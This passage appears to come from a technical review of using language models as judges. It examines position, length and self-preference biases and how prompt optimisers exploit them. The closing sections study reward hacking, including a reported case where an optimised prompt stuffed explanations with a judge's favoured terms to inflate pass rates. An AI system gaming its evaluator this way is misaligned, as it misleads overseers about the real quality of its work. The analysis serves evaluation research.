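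The theorem is less useful when a judge compares two evenly matched prompts. Each prompt wins about half the time, and any worthwhile judge agrees with people more often than that, so the theorem's condition fails. The saving in labels still depends on $\rho^2$. If the judge's errors favour each prompt equally often and there are no ties, $\rho^2$ equals $(2r-1)^2$, where $r$ is the judge's rate of agreement with people. The saving is then at most 16% of the labels for a judge with 70% agreement, 49% for one with 85%, and 81% for one with 95%. GPT-4 agreed with experts about 85% of the time on MT-Bench.

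### Position bias

To measure position bias, experimenters show the judge the same two outputs in both orders and check whether it picks the same output each time. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, tested eight judges this way. On average, 31.4% of their verdicts were inconsistent after the swap, and the rate was 24.4% even for the most consistent judge. Long outputs can make the problem worse. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were inconsistent on 78.7% of the pairs in one dataset.

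*Reliability without Validity* used a different measure. It ran each pair in both orders and recorded how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, and frontier and reasoning models generally did better than small, cheap ones. But this measure can miss inconsistency, because a judge that picks whichever answer comes first on some pairs and whichever comes second on equally many others would still score 0.

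Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, measured position and length effects together in fifteen judges. They built sets of 30 answers to factual questions from true and false statements, so they knew how good each answer was. To some answers they added authoritative-sounding clauses with no new content. The judges compared every pair in both orders, and a statistical model estimated how much the elaboration and the position influenced their choices. Half of the judges are shown here:

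| Judge | Sets tested | Preference for elaboration | Preference for the first position | Share of the five best answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | +1.78 | +0.35 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | +1.32 | −1.30 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | −0.84 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3 | +0.63 | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +0.46 | +1.42 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | +0.95 | 1.00 |
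| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | +1.36 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | +0.05 | 0.93 |

Most of the stronger judges had a weaker preference for elaboration, but several strongly preferred whichever answer came first. Claude Opus 4.8 had a fitted position value of 1.36, which means it would choose the first of two equally good answers about 80% of the time. It still found all five of the best answers because it saw each pair in both orders and those answers were clearly better than the rest. The Opus result comes from only one set of answers.

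A judge's position bias can also change with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost none in this experiment, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a dataset of summaries, it gave 908 order-dependent verdicts. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 142 order-dependent verdicts. A published bias figure therefore doesn't replace testing the judge on one's own outputs in both orders.

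*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the pairs that cause most inconsistency often matter least for recovering a ranking, because the two answers are close in quality. This makes inconsistency less of a concern for a leaderboard of very different models than for a comparison of two well-optimised prompts, where most pairs may be close.

Judging each pair in both orders prevents position bias from deciding the winner. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses a common rule that counts a win only if the judge picks the same output both times, and otherwise records a tie. Suppose method A wins 40% of pairs in both orders, B wins 30%, and on the remaining 30% the judge always picks whichever output comes first. With only one order, A would win 70% of pairs if its outputs always came first, but would lose 40% to 60% if they always came second. With the rule, A wins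 40% to 30%, with 30% ties.

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judge calls, and it's still unclear which output was better when the result is a tie. A judge that always chose the second answer would produce only ties, so papers should report the tie rate alongside the win rate.

### Length and style

Length bias is harder to measure, because a longer answer may deserve to win. *Judging the Judges* (2026) therefore used two kinds of pairs. In the first, the longer answer contained extra filler. In the second, the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one, so the longer one was more complete. All five judges were 88% to 100% accurate on the truncated pairs, but they reacted differently to filler. On a measure where positive values mean a preference for the longer answer, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04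 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias in *Reliability without Validity*, so a judge can have little of one bias and a lot of another. The result for Llama 3.3 70B also matters for prompt optimisation, because PDO's main experiments used it to choose between prompts.

If human preferences are available, experimenters can measure length bias without writing special pairs. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) subtracts the judge's accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is better from its accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better. A judge that is 85% accurate when the longer answer is better and 60% accurate when the shorter one is better has a length bias of 25 points, even though its average accuracy might look acceptable.

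Whether a judge prefers a longer answer depends partly on what the extra words contain. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content, and it chose the more elaborate answer every time. However, it penalised obvious padding. They conclude that the bias is towards apparent substance rather than length. This may explain why GPT-4o looks neutral in *Judging the Judges* while *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports signs that it favours longer answers where people preferred concise ones. Earlier research reviewed in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) found that GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

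GPT-4o-mini also chose the answer with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, in every pair that Xu and colleagues used to test for this bias. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct a preference for length or formatting, because the longer or better-formatted answer keeps its advantage in both positions. In their ranking experiment, taking a majority vote over both orders found 61% of the best answers, the same as counting wins. Correcting for elaboration raised this to 85%.

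### When length control helps

Length control estimates what the result would have been if the answers had been equally long. A typical method fits a statistical model to the judge's choices, with one term for quality and another for length, then removes the length term. Xu and colleagues show that the judge's choices alone cannot separate the two. Suppose answer $i$ has quality $\theta_i$ and length $x_i$, and the judge gives a bonus of $c$ for each unit of length. Leaving position aside, its choice between $a$ and $b$ depends only on

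$$(\theta_a + c\,x_a) - (\theta_b + c\,x_b).$$

If the length bonus were smaller by $\delta$ and each answer's quality were higher by $\delta x_i$, where $x_i$ measures the answer's length, every choice would be exactly as likely as before. Even with 26 times as many comparisons, the data contained no information about how to divide the judge's preference between quality and length. If method A's outputs are long and B's are short, no number of verdicts can show whether A won because of its content or its length.

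Length-control methods avoid this problem by assuming that length and quality are unrelated, and they help when that is roughly true. Xu and colleagues tested a correction for length and format on LLMBar, a dataset that includes pairs in which the worse answer is superficially attractive. It raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the human verdict from 58% to 86% on one group of these pairs and from 63% to 80% on another. They fitted the correction using human labels, so these gains show what is possible when such labels exist.

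On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, people tended to rate longer summaries higher. Correcting for length removed real differences in quality, and the share of the best summaries found fell from 52% to 43%. A similar correction on Nectar, where the reference rankings come from GPT-4, reduced the equivalent share from 58% to 52%. A length correction would also reduce the credit given to a prompt that makes a legal answer longer by adding a missing legal test.

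An experimenter can measure the bias directly by writing the same content in a terse and an elaborate version and having the judge compare the two in both orders. Because the content is the same, a judge that consistently picks the elaborate version is biased towards elaboration. In a prompt-optimisation study, the experimenter could do this with a sample of real outputs, after checking that the rewriting neither added nor removed information. Xu and colleagues found that including such pairs let them measure the length bonus without assuming anything about how length relates to quality.

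A few trusted comparisons can also show whether to apply a correction. Xu and colleagues applied one only if the corrected ranking agreed with those comparisons at least as well as the original ranking did. With ten or more trusted comparisons, no harmful correction passed this test in their experiments, though they put the upper limit on its failure rate at 6%. But even with 40 comparisons, only 59% of appropriate corrections passed.

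### How an optimiser could gain from these biases

Suppose prompts A and B lead to equally good content, but A also includes instructions to use headings and explain fully. On 60 of 100 questions, one answer is clearly better, and each prompt wins 30. On the other 40, the judge can't distinguish the answers by content and picks the longer one, which is A's. A wins 70 to 30. Judging each pair in both orders gives the same result. Even if B had the better content on 40 of the 60 clear cases, A would still win 60 to 40.

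An optimiser can find this advantage without being told to lengthen answers, if it tries a prompt that happens to do so and keeps it because the judge approves. SPO guided its MT-Bench search with GPT-4o-mini, which chose the elaborate and the formatted answer every time in Xu and colleagues' tests. A revision that merely added structure would probably have won its round and become the starting point for the next one. GPT-4o, which did SPO's final scoring, was nearly neutral towards filler in *Judging the Judges*, but it may still prefer formatting or elaboration that looks useful.

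To find out whether a real optimiser benefited in this way, a reader would need to know the typical length and format of the answers before and after optimisation. A win is weak evidence of better content if the winning method's answers are twice as long as the other's and the judge is known to favour elaboration. These biases are unlikely to explain the win if both methods' answers are similar in length and format.

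### Choosing between candidate judges

The most useful test of a judge uses outputs from the methods under comparison. A few dozen pairs, shown in both orders, will reveal a strong position bias, and terse and elaborate versions of the same answers will reveal a strong preference for elaboration. If the questions are hard and have no reference answers, it also helps to check whether the judge can solve them. A frontier model is most likely to be worth its price on such questions. Xu and colleagues estimate that it costs 10 to 100 times as much per comparison as a cheap judge.

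Better settings can be an alternative to a bigger model. Salinas and colleagues searched 4,480 combinations of seven open-weight models, 80 prompts, four temperatures (which control the randomness of a model's output) and whether the judge saw the answers in one order or both. They tested every combination on a ninth of their human-labelled comparisons, then the best third of the combinations on a third of them, and the best ninth on all of them. The search cost about $2,000. The usual method, which tests each judge on whole leaderboards, would have cost an estimated $2 million. The resulting judges outperformed earlier ones that relied on closed models.

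Using several judges can reduce errors that are specific to one model. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged the ratings of three models, the average deviation from human ratings fell by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. Most of the benefit came from adding the second judge, and a fourth or fifth added little. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that the judges share, so if all three models score elaborate answers too highly, the method that produces those answers will still get an inflated score.

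## Self-preference and family ties between judge, optimiser and task model

In the law-exam experiments, Qwen3-32B scored its own answers about five points higher than DeepSeek-V3 scored them. The difference may reflect self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs, or those of its model family, higher than their quality warrants. It may also arise because Qwen3-32B scores all models' answers more leniently.

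Pairwise judging removes the effect of a judge's general leniency, but a high win rate for the judge's own answers is still weak evidence of self-preference. A strong model should prefer its own answers to a weak model's most of the time, because they are usually better. To detect self-preference, an experimenter also needs to know how often the judge's answers are in fact better.

### Subtracting gold judgments

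Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, estimate this from a majority vote of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They call the result the gold judgment. If $W_J$ is the win rate that judge $J$ gives its own answers and $W_{\text{gold}}$ is the win rate that the gold judgments give the same answers, then

$$\text{DBG} = W_J - W_{\text{gold}}.$$

The study paired models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families and had both models in each pair judge the two sets of answers, in both orders. The questions were 500 examples from each of three datasets, covering general instructions (AlpacaEval), translation and truthfulness.

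On AlpacaEval, the gold judgments gave Qwen2.5 72B's answers a win rate of 54.5% against Llama 3.1 70B's. The win rate was 52.3% with Qwen as judge, 2.2 points below the gold figure, and 50.0% with Llama as judge, 4.5 points below. Llama's judgments therefore favoured its own answers, while Qwen's did not. Without the gold judgments, the higher win rate under Qwen could be mistaken for self-preference.

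DBG scores were generally lower for larger judges. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B, and the 14-billion model scored 2.1. Scores as low as 2.1 are hard to interpret because the gold judgments also contain errors. On 100 questions that people also judged, the gold judgments agreed with them on 74 and gave one model a win rate of 66%, compared with 63% from people.

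A small bias affects the score most when two answers are close in quality, as they often are when two well-optimised prompts compete. Chen, Wang and colleagues model the judge's chance of picking its own answer as $\sigma(\delta + b)$, where $\delta$ is that answer's true advantage in quality, $b$ is the bias, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With $b = 0.2$, the judge picks its own answer 55% of the time instead of 50% when the two answers are equally good, and 90% instead of 88% when its own is clearly better ($\delta = 2$).

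A more serious problem is that poor judgement can look like self-preference. A judge that guesses at random picks its own answer half the time. If its answers are better in only 8% of comparisons, its DBG score is 42 points (50 minus 8), even though it has no preference for itself.

### Comparing with answers the judge did not write

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this problem by adding a control group. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's, and measured how often the judge preferred its own answer anyway. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the reference. If the judge picks both losing answers equally often, authorship makes no difference. They applied this control to four earlier set-ups, including the one from *Beyond the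 Surface*. The table gives some of the results:

| Judge | Task | Judge picks its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
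| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The smallest Qwen model was guessing, since it chose its own worse answers about half the time and other models' worse answers just as often. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

The large judges still clearly preferred their own wrong answers on MMLU, although the figures for the two largest come from only 50 and 58 questions. This is compatible with their low DBG scores, because a strong model gives so few wrong answers that even a marked preference for them changes few verdicts. The control is also imperfect, since two answers that both lost to the reference may not be equally bad.

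Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, look at answers of equal quality instead. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers count as equal if their average marks differ by no more than 0.25. The measure then has three parts:

1. The judge compares its own answer with an equal answer from another model, in both orders. The share of pairs in which it picks its own answer both times is the Probabilistic Inclination Ratio (PIR).
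2. The judge compares two equal answers from other models, one of which the experimenters have designated as the target. The share of pairs in which it picks the target both times is the Null-PIR.
3. Self-preference is PIR minus Null-PIR.

| Judge | PIR | Null-PIR | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 0.476 | 0.352 | +0.124 |
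| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight of the twenty judges significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant preference. The two DeepSeek-V3 versions differ by 0.2, so a figure for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

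Yang, Hu and colleagues subtract Null-PIR to remove general preferences for a style or length, but this can't fully do so. The experimenters can designate either answer in a pair as the target, so Null-PIR is on average half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. Subtracting it corrects for inconsistency but not for how the judge's own answers differ from other models' answers. Suppose a judge always prefers bullet points and always uses them, while half of the other models' answers have them. When both answers have bullet points or neither does, the judge picks whichever comes first. Its PIR is 0.5 and its Null-PIR is 0.25, so its self-preference score is 0.25 even though who wrote the answers doesn't affect its choices.

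The equal-quality pairs are also only approximately equal. GPT-5's and Gemini's marks for the same answer differed by 0.54 on average, more than twice the threshold for calling two answers equal. If both models overrated Claude's answers, Claude would appear biased against itself.

Another possible baseline is the other judges' scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, had models judge one another's answers on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user questions, and compared each model's score for itself with the average score it got from the rest. The deviations ranged from −38% for GPT-4o to +90% for GLM-4-Flash, and from −21% to +56% on a second dataset. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the consensus can itself be biased. GPT-4o may have scored its own answers too low, or the other judges may have scored them too high.

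### When a judge is right to prefer itself

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions, so that answers could be checked for correctness. Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Stronger models picked their own answers more often and were also better judges. The correlation between a model's accuracy on the questions and its accuracy as a judge was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for multiple choice and 0.90 for programming.

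They call self-preference legitimate when the judge's own answer is correct and the other is wrong. On mathematics questions where exactly one answer was correct, 96.6% of the cases in which Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer were legitimate. This figure offers limited reassurance, because a judge that always chose its own answer would also score 96.6% if that answer was correct on 96.6% of those questions.

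The judge's choices are more informative when its own answer is wrong and the other model's is right. In these cases, Qwen2.5 72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% in multiple choice. The control group showed that part of this comes from the difficulty of the questions rather than from authorship. Whichever explanation holds, a judge's verdict on its own work is unreliable for questions it cannot answer.

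### Preference for the same model family

When two optimisers share a task model, that model writes all the answers, so the judge can't favour its own answers over another model's. But the judge may be related to a model that wrote one of the prompts, so it matters whether self-preference extends to related models.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four model families judge one another's answers to 194 prompts. Every family judged every pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts, and no judge saw its own outputs. If a judge changed its choice when the order was reversed, each side got half a win. The table compares two measures of family preference. The first takes one judge's support for its own family and subtracts its average support for the other families. The second takes the support one family's answers get from their own family's judge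 and subtracts the support they get from the other three judges. The first figure is calculated from the published support rates.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Same judge, different answers | Same answers, different judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +5.6 | +3.4 |
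| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | +7.6 |

The first measure makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair, mostly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. By the second measure, the two families are equally biased, and the average bias across all four families is 6.7 points. The effect stayed about the same when Awuni and colleagues added human verdicts as a separate control for quality. It may be an underestimate, because the judges contradicted themselves on 55.4% of pairs after the swap, and the resulting ties hide any preference.

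Evidence from other families is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025), which also controls for quality, found that GPT and Claude judges favour their own families but Llama and Mistral judges don't. Llama also had the smallest lift in Awuni and colleagues' experiment. In *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a study of personality traits in chatbot answers, replacing a Gemini annotator with a Claude one lowered the Gemini models' trait scores by 0.025 and raised the Claude models' by 0.016, relative to GPT models. The differences were significant for fewer than half the traits tested.

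### Recognition, familiar text and shared training

The cause of self-preference matters for prompt optimisation because a prompt can change an answer's style but not which model wrote it. If judges favour a familiar style, a prompt written by a model from the judge's family could pass that style on to a different task model and so raise its scores. The prompt would bring no such advantage if judges favour only answers that they recognise as their own.

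The idea that judges recognise their own work goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024). They found that the better a model was at identifying its own news summaries, the more it preferred them. This correlation does not show that recognition causes the preference. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with a control group, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose a worse summary less often when it was their own than when another model had written it. The rerun used GPT-5 to judge which summaries were worse and had only 59 to 173 summaries per test.

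Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated authorship from writing style. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, so the wording could not reveal which model had made a selection. The same ten models then rated the selections from 1 to 7.

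Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave higher average marks to their own selections. This difference fell to 0.003 points once the analysis adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar marks. In a second experiment, the judges saw selections labelled either as their own or as another language model's, and half of the labels were false. The "own" label raised the average mark by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, and all ten judges gave higher marks under it. The selection's true source had no detectable effect.

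A repeat with research proposals found a smaller shift, of 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The "own" label raised novelty scores but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

Judges clearly react when they are told who wrote something, but it is less certain that they react to authorship they have to infer. Chae and colleagues think their results count against familiarity as the cause of self-preference, since each model had a distinctive pattern of choices and still showed no self-preference without labels. But their design removed differences in wording, which make ordinary text more or less predictable to a model, so it is a weak test of whether judges prefer familiar writing.

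Awuni and colleagues measured familiarity directly, as the probability a judge assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) of an answer. This probability was about twice as high for answers from the judge's own family. Adding this measure to their statistical model reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes the preference, since something else could make a text both predictable and appealing to a judge.

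Experiments that change the text or the judge give stronger evidence that style matters. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in one attractive style, Llama 3.1 8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same set of conversations, which gave DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1. The developers' own chat versions, which had different training data, scored 6.1 and 7.6. Training two models on the same data apparently makes each one's answers more familiar to the other.

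Shared training may also explain preferences within a family. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write and judge image captions. All twelve favoured their own captions, and some favoured captions from related models. Koyama and colleagues tentatively attribute the preference for related models to reused components and overlapping training data.

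### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model from an unrelated family that was trained on the judge's outputs. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, which each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these student models against each other.

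Their preference leakage score compares the win rate that a student gets from its own teacher with the win rate it gets from the rival's teacher. If the teacher gives it 60% and the rival's teacher 40%, the average is 50%, and the teacher's figure is 20% above that. The score is the mean of this percentage for the two students:

| Teachers, who are also the judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
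|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score measures disagreement between two judges, so it can't detect a preference they share. GPT-4o and Llama may therefore not be neutral, even though their scores are near zero.

Leakage grew with the share of the training data that came from the judge's model, and it was worst in the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models pick up mostly superficial features, such as format. The bias was stronger on subjective questions. The judges had difficulty recognising their own students' answers, so a judge can evidently favour text in its own style without identifying its source.

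### Reducing the bias

The simplest precaution is to hide authorship from the judge. A judge can score the same answers differently if its instructions describe them as its own earlier work or as another model's.

Yang, Hu and colleagues had the judge pick the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority of the five choices deciding the winner. In four judges with a strong self-preference, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%.

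Asking the judge to reason before it decides is less dependable. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it substantially reduced harmful self-preference. But with the control group added, Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, and Qwen judges often became more biased. Yang, Hu and colleagues also found that bias increased slightly in some cases.

Rewriting all the answers in one style addresses the likely cause, but the rewriting model could add or remove content, and style may be part of what a prompt is supposed to improve. Rewriting is more useful as a diagnostic, because if a method's lead then disappears, it depended on presentation.

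A panel of judges from several families can dilute each family's preference, provided that no family dominates. In Awuni and colleagues' data, changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to pull each judge's ratings towards the consensus. This raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81, but it would also reinforce any preference that most of the judges share.

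### What this means for comparing optimisers

If two prompt optimisers use the same task model, a judge that favours that model's answers favours both methods, and the shared bias cancels in the gap equation. Plain self-preference is therefore a small concern when, for example, Llama 3.3 70B judges its own answers under two different prompts. It matters much more when a study compares different task models, such as a small model with an optimised prompt and a bigger model with an unoptimised one.

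Family ties may not affect all methods equally if their prompts come from different sources. Suppose GPT-5 writes the prompts for method A, people write those for method B, and a GPT model judges the answers of a Llama task model. GPT-5's instructions may specify a certain structure or tone, and its worked examples show the task model what an answer should look like. If the Llama model's answers come to resemble GPT's, the judge may score A higher for that resemblance. Worked examples seem more likely than instructions to have this effect, because the task model can copy them directly.

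This is an inference from the evidence on style and leakage. Any effect is probably weaker than the one Li and colleagues found, because their student models learned from up to 30,000 examples, while a prompt contains a handful. It would also be smaller than the 6.7-point family lift if a prompt passes on only part of a model family's style. But the margins between optimisers are often only a few points, so even a small effect could matter.

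Self-preference is more likely to affect a comparison between an optimised prompt and a human-written one than a comparison between two optimisers that use the same optimiser model. It could also favour a method that adds worked examples written by a model from the judge's family over one that only rewrites instructions. The risk is more direct when the judge reads the prompts themselves, as GPT-4.1 did when it checked PrefPO's GPT-5-written prompts for gaming.

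No published experiment seems to have varied the optimiser model's family relative to the judge's. The closest is by Wu and colleagues, who raised the possibility of "judge circularity", in which a judge favours prompts it helped to select. They found that PDO stayed ahead of SPO when judges from other families re-scored the stored answers, which makes it less likely that PDO's lead depended on the Llama judge. But only the judge changed, so the result doesn't show whether the optimiser model's family matters.

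A direct test would use one optimiser, one task model and two optimiser models from different families, $F$ and $G$. The task model should come from a third family. An answer key, or a judge unrelated to either, should guide the search, so that the two sets of prompts differ only because of who wrote them. After several runs with each optimiser model, one judge from $F$ and one from $G$ would score all the stored answers. If $S_J(p_W)$ is judge $J$'s average mark for answers under the prompts that $W$ wrote, the family effect is

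$$I = \big[S_F(p_F) - S_F(p_G)\big] - \big[S_G(p_F) - S_G(p_G)\big].$$

Any true difference in quality between the two sets of prompts appears in both brackets and cancels. Suppose judge $F$ gives 82 to answers under its own family's prompts and 78 to answers under $G$'s, while judge $G$ gives the same answers 79 and 80, respectively. Then $I = (82 - 78) - (79 - 80) = 5$. If both judges are equally biased, each favours its own family's prompts by 2.5 points, and $F$'s prompts are truly better by 1.5 points.

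A positive $I$ could also arise because one judge uses a narrower range of marks and so gives a smaller gap. The result is more convincing when the two judges prefer different prompts, as they do here, or when several judges from each family show the same pattern. Running the test with and without worked examples would show whether the effect depends on them. Having an unrelated model rewrite all the answers in one style would show how much of the effect depends on style.

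## When the optimiser learns from the judge

A judge that only scores finished prompts can misreport which one is better, but a judge used during optimisation also influences what the prompts become. The optimiser keeps the candidates that the judge scores highly and writes new ones from them, so wording that benefits from one of the judge's mistakes is more likely to survive than wording that doesn't. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report on running prompt optimisers in production, says that a biased judge used once gives a wrong number, while one used as a search target leads the search in the wrong direction round after round.

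Suppose one revision in fifty includes a phrase that earns ten undeserved points. Someone who compares two ordinary prompts probably won't encounter such a phrase. A search has a 64% chance of including at least one such revision if it tries 50, and an 87% chance if it tries 100. The prompt with the phrase then probably becomes the current best, and later revisions inherit the phrase.

Random errors also inflate the winning score when a search picks the highest-scoring prompt. Suppose 50 prompts are equally good, but their average marks on the search questions vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The top mark will be about 6.7 points too high on average. Testing the winner on new questions removes this inflation, but it doesn't remove the ten points from the phrase if the same judge marks the new answers.

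### Judged reward and intended reward

A second paper, Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, sets the problem out formally. The intended reward $T(p)$ is the average mark that the outputs under prompt $p$ deserve, and the judged reward $S(p)$ is the average that the judge gives them. The gap $g(p) = S(p) - T(p)$ is the same bias as in the comparison of two methods, here measured for a single prompt. The sign of overoptimisation is that, from one round $t$ to the next, judged reward rises while intended reward falls:

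$$S(p_{t+1}) > S(p_t) \quad\text{and}\quad T(p_{t+1}) < T(p_t).$$

A search can also exploit the judge without making the outputs worse. Suppose the original prompt's answers deserve 62 and get 70 from the judge, while the optimised prompt's answers deserve 64 and get 85. Intended reward has risen slightly, so this isn't overoptimisation, but 13 of the 15 points gained are undeserved. Those 13 points are $g(p) - g(p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the original prompt. Subtracting $g(p_0)$ removes the bias that was there at the start and leaves the bias that the search added. Nobody observes $T$ directly, so researchers estimate it from expert reviews or independent tests, which have their own errors.

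If the judge's only error is to add the same amount to every output's score, the search makes the same choices as it would with a perfect judge, because the bias cancels when outputs are compared. A judge whose errors average zero can be worse for the search if it greatly overrates one kind of answer that the optimiser can learn to produce.

Wahi illustrates this with an artificial model that gives only five kinds of answer. The three common kinds make up 96% of its answers, and the judge's marks for them are within 0.1 of what they deserve. Two rare kinds deserve 0.4 and 0.1, but the judge gives them 0.92 and 1.00. The optimiser in this example draws several answers and keeps the one that the judge likes best. Calculating the averages from the published values gives:

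| Answers drawn | Judged reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With eight draws, the intended reward more than doubles because the judge can reject the many poor answers. By 100 draws, the optimiser usually selects an answer the judge overrates, and the result is worse than taking the first answer. Judged reward keeps rising throughout, so it doesn't show when to stop. Checking the judge on ordinary answers would also have given little warning, since only 4% of them are of the two kinds it overrates.

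Intended reward doesn't always rise before it falls. In another version of the example, the judge greatly overrates the most common answer, which is worthless. Choosing the answer the judge prefers from just two then cuts intended reward from 0.31 to 0.18. Wahi chose these numbers for illustration, so they aren't evidence about real language models. Gao and colleagues studied the same rise and fall in the training of model weights in 2023.

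### A prompt that adopted the judge's vocabulary

The clearest example from prompt optimisation comes from Wahi's field report. On the compliance tasks, an agent had to decide whether a contract clause broke a policy, quote the offending passage and explain the problem. Human reviewers had already done all three. The decision and the quotation had their own scores, and a judge decided whether the agent's explanation matched the reviewer's.

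This judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms, and the pass rate on explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The agent's precision in finding defects didn't change. If the explanation score had been the only one, the new prompt would have looked like a great success.

Wahi may slightly overstate the case by attributing the whole gain to vocabulary. The report also describes a correct explanation that the judge rejected for lacking a standard phrase. The original 23.1% was therefore probably too low, and some of the rise may have come from good explanations getting the credit they deserved. Finding defects and explaining them are also different skills, so unchanged precision doesn't prove that the explanations were no better. Human ratings of the explanations before and after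 the change would distinguish these possibilities.

The figures come from single runs, and the agents, judges and optimisers all belonged to one unnamed family of proprietary models. Most compliance test sets had 16 to 19 cases. In a set that small, 23.1% must mean 3 out of 13, but no whole number out of 13 gives 80.0%, so the two rates probably cover different numbers of explanations. Rerunning an unchanged test usually moved the result by at most one case, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Wahi's framework paper cites the same incident and adds no new experiments with language models, so the two papers provide only one observation. That observation is good evidence that a prompt optimiser can exploit a judge in this way, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

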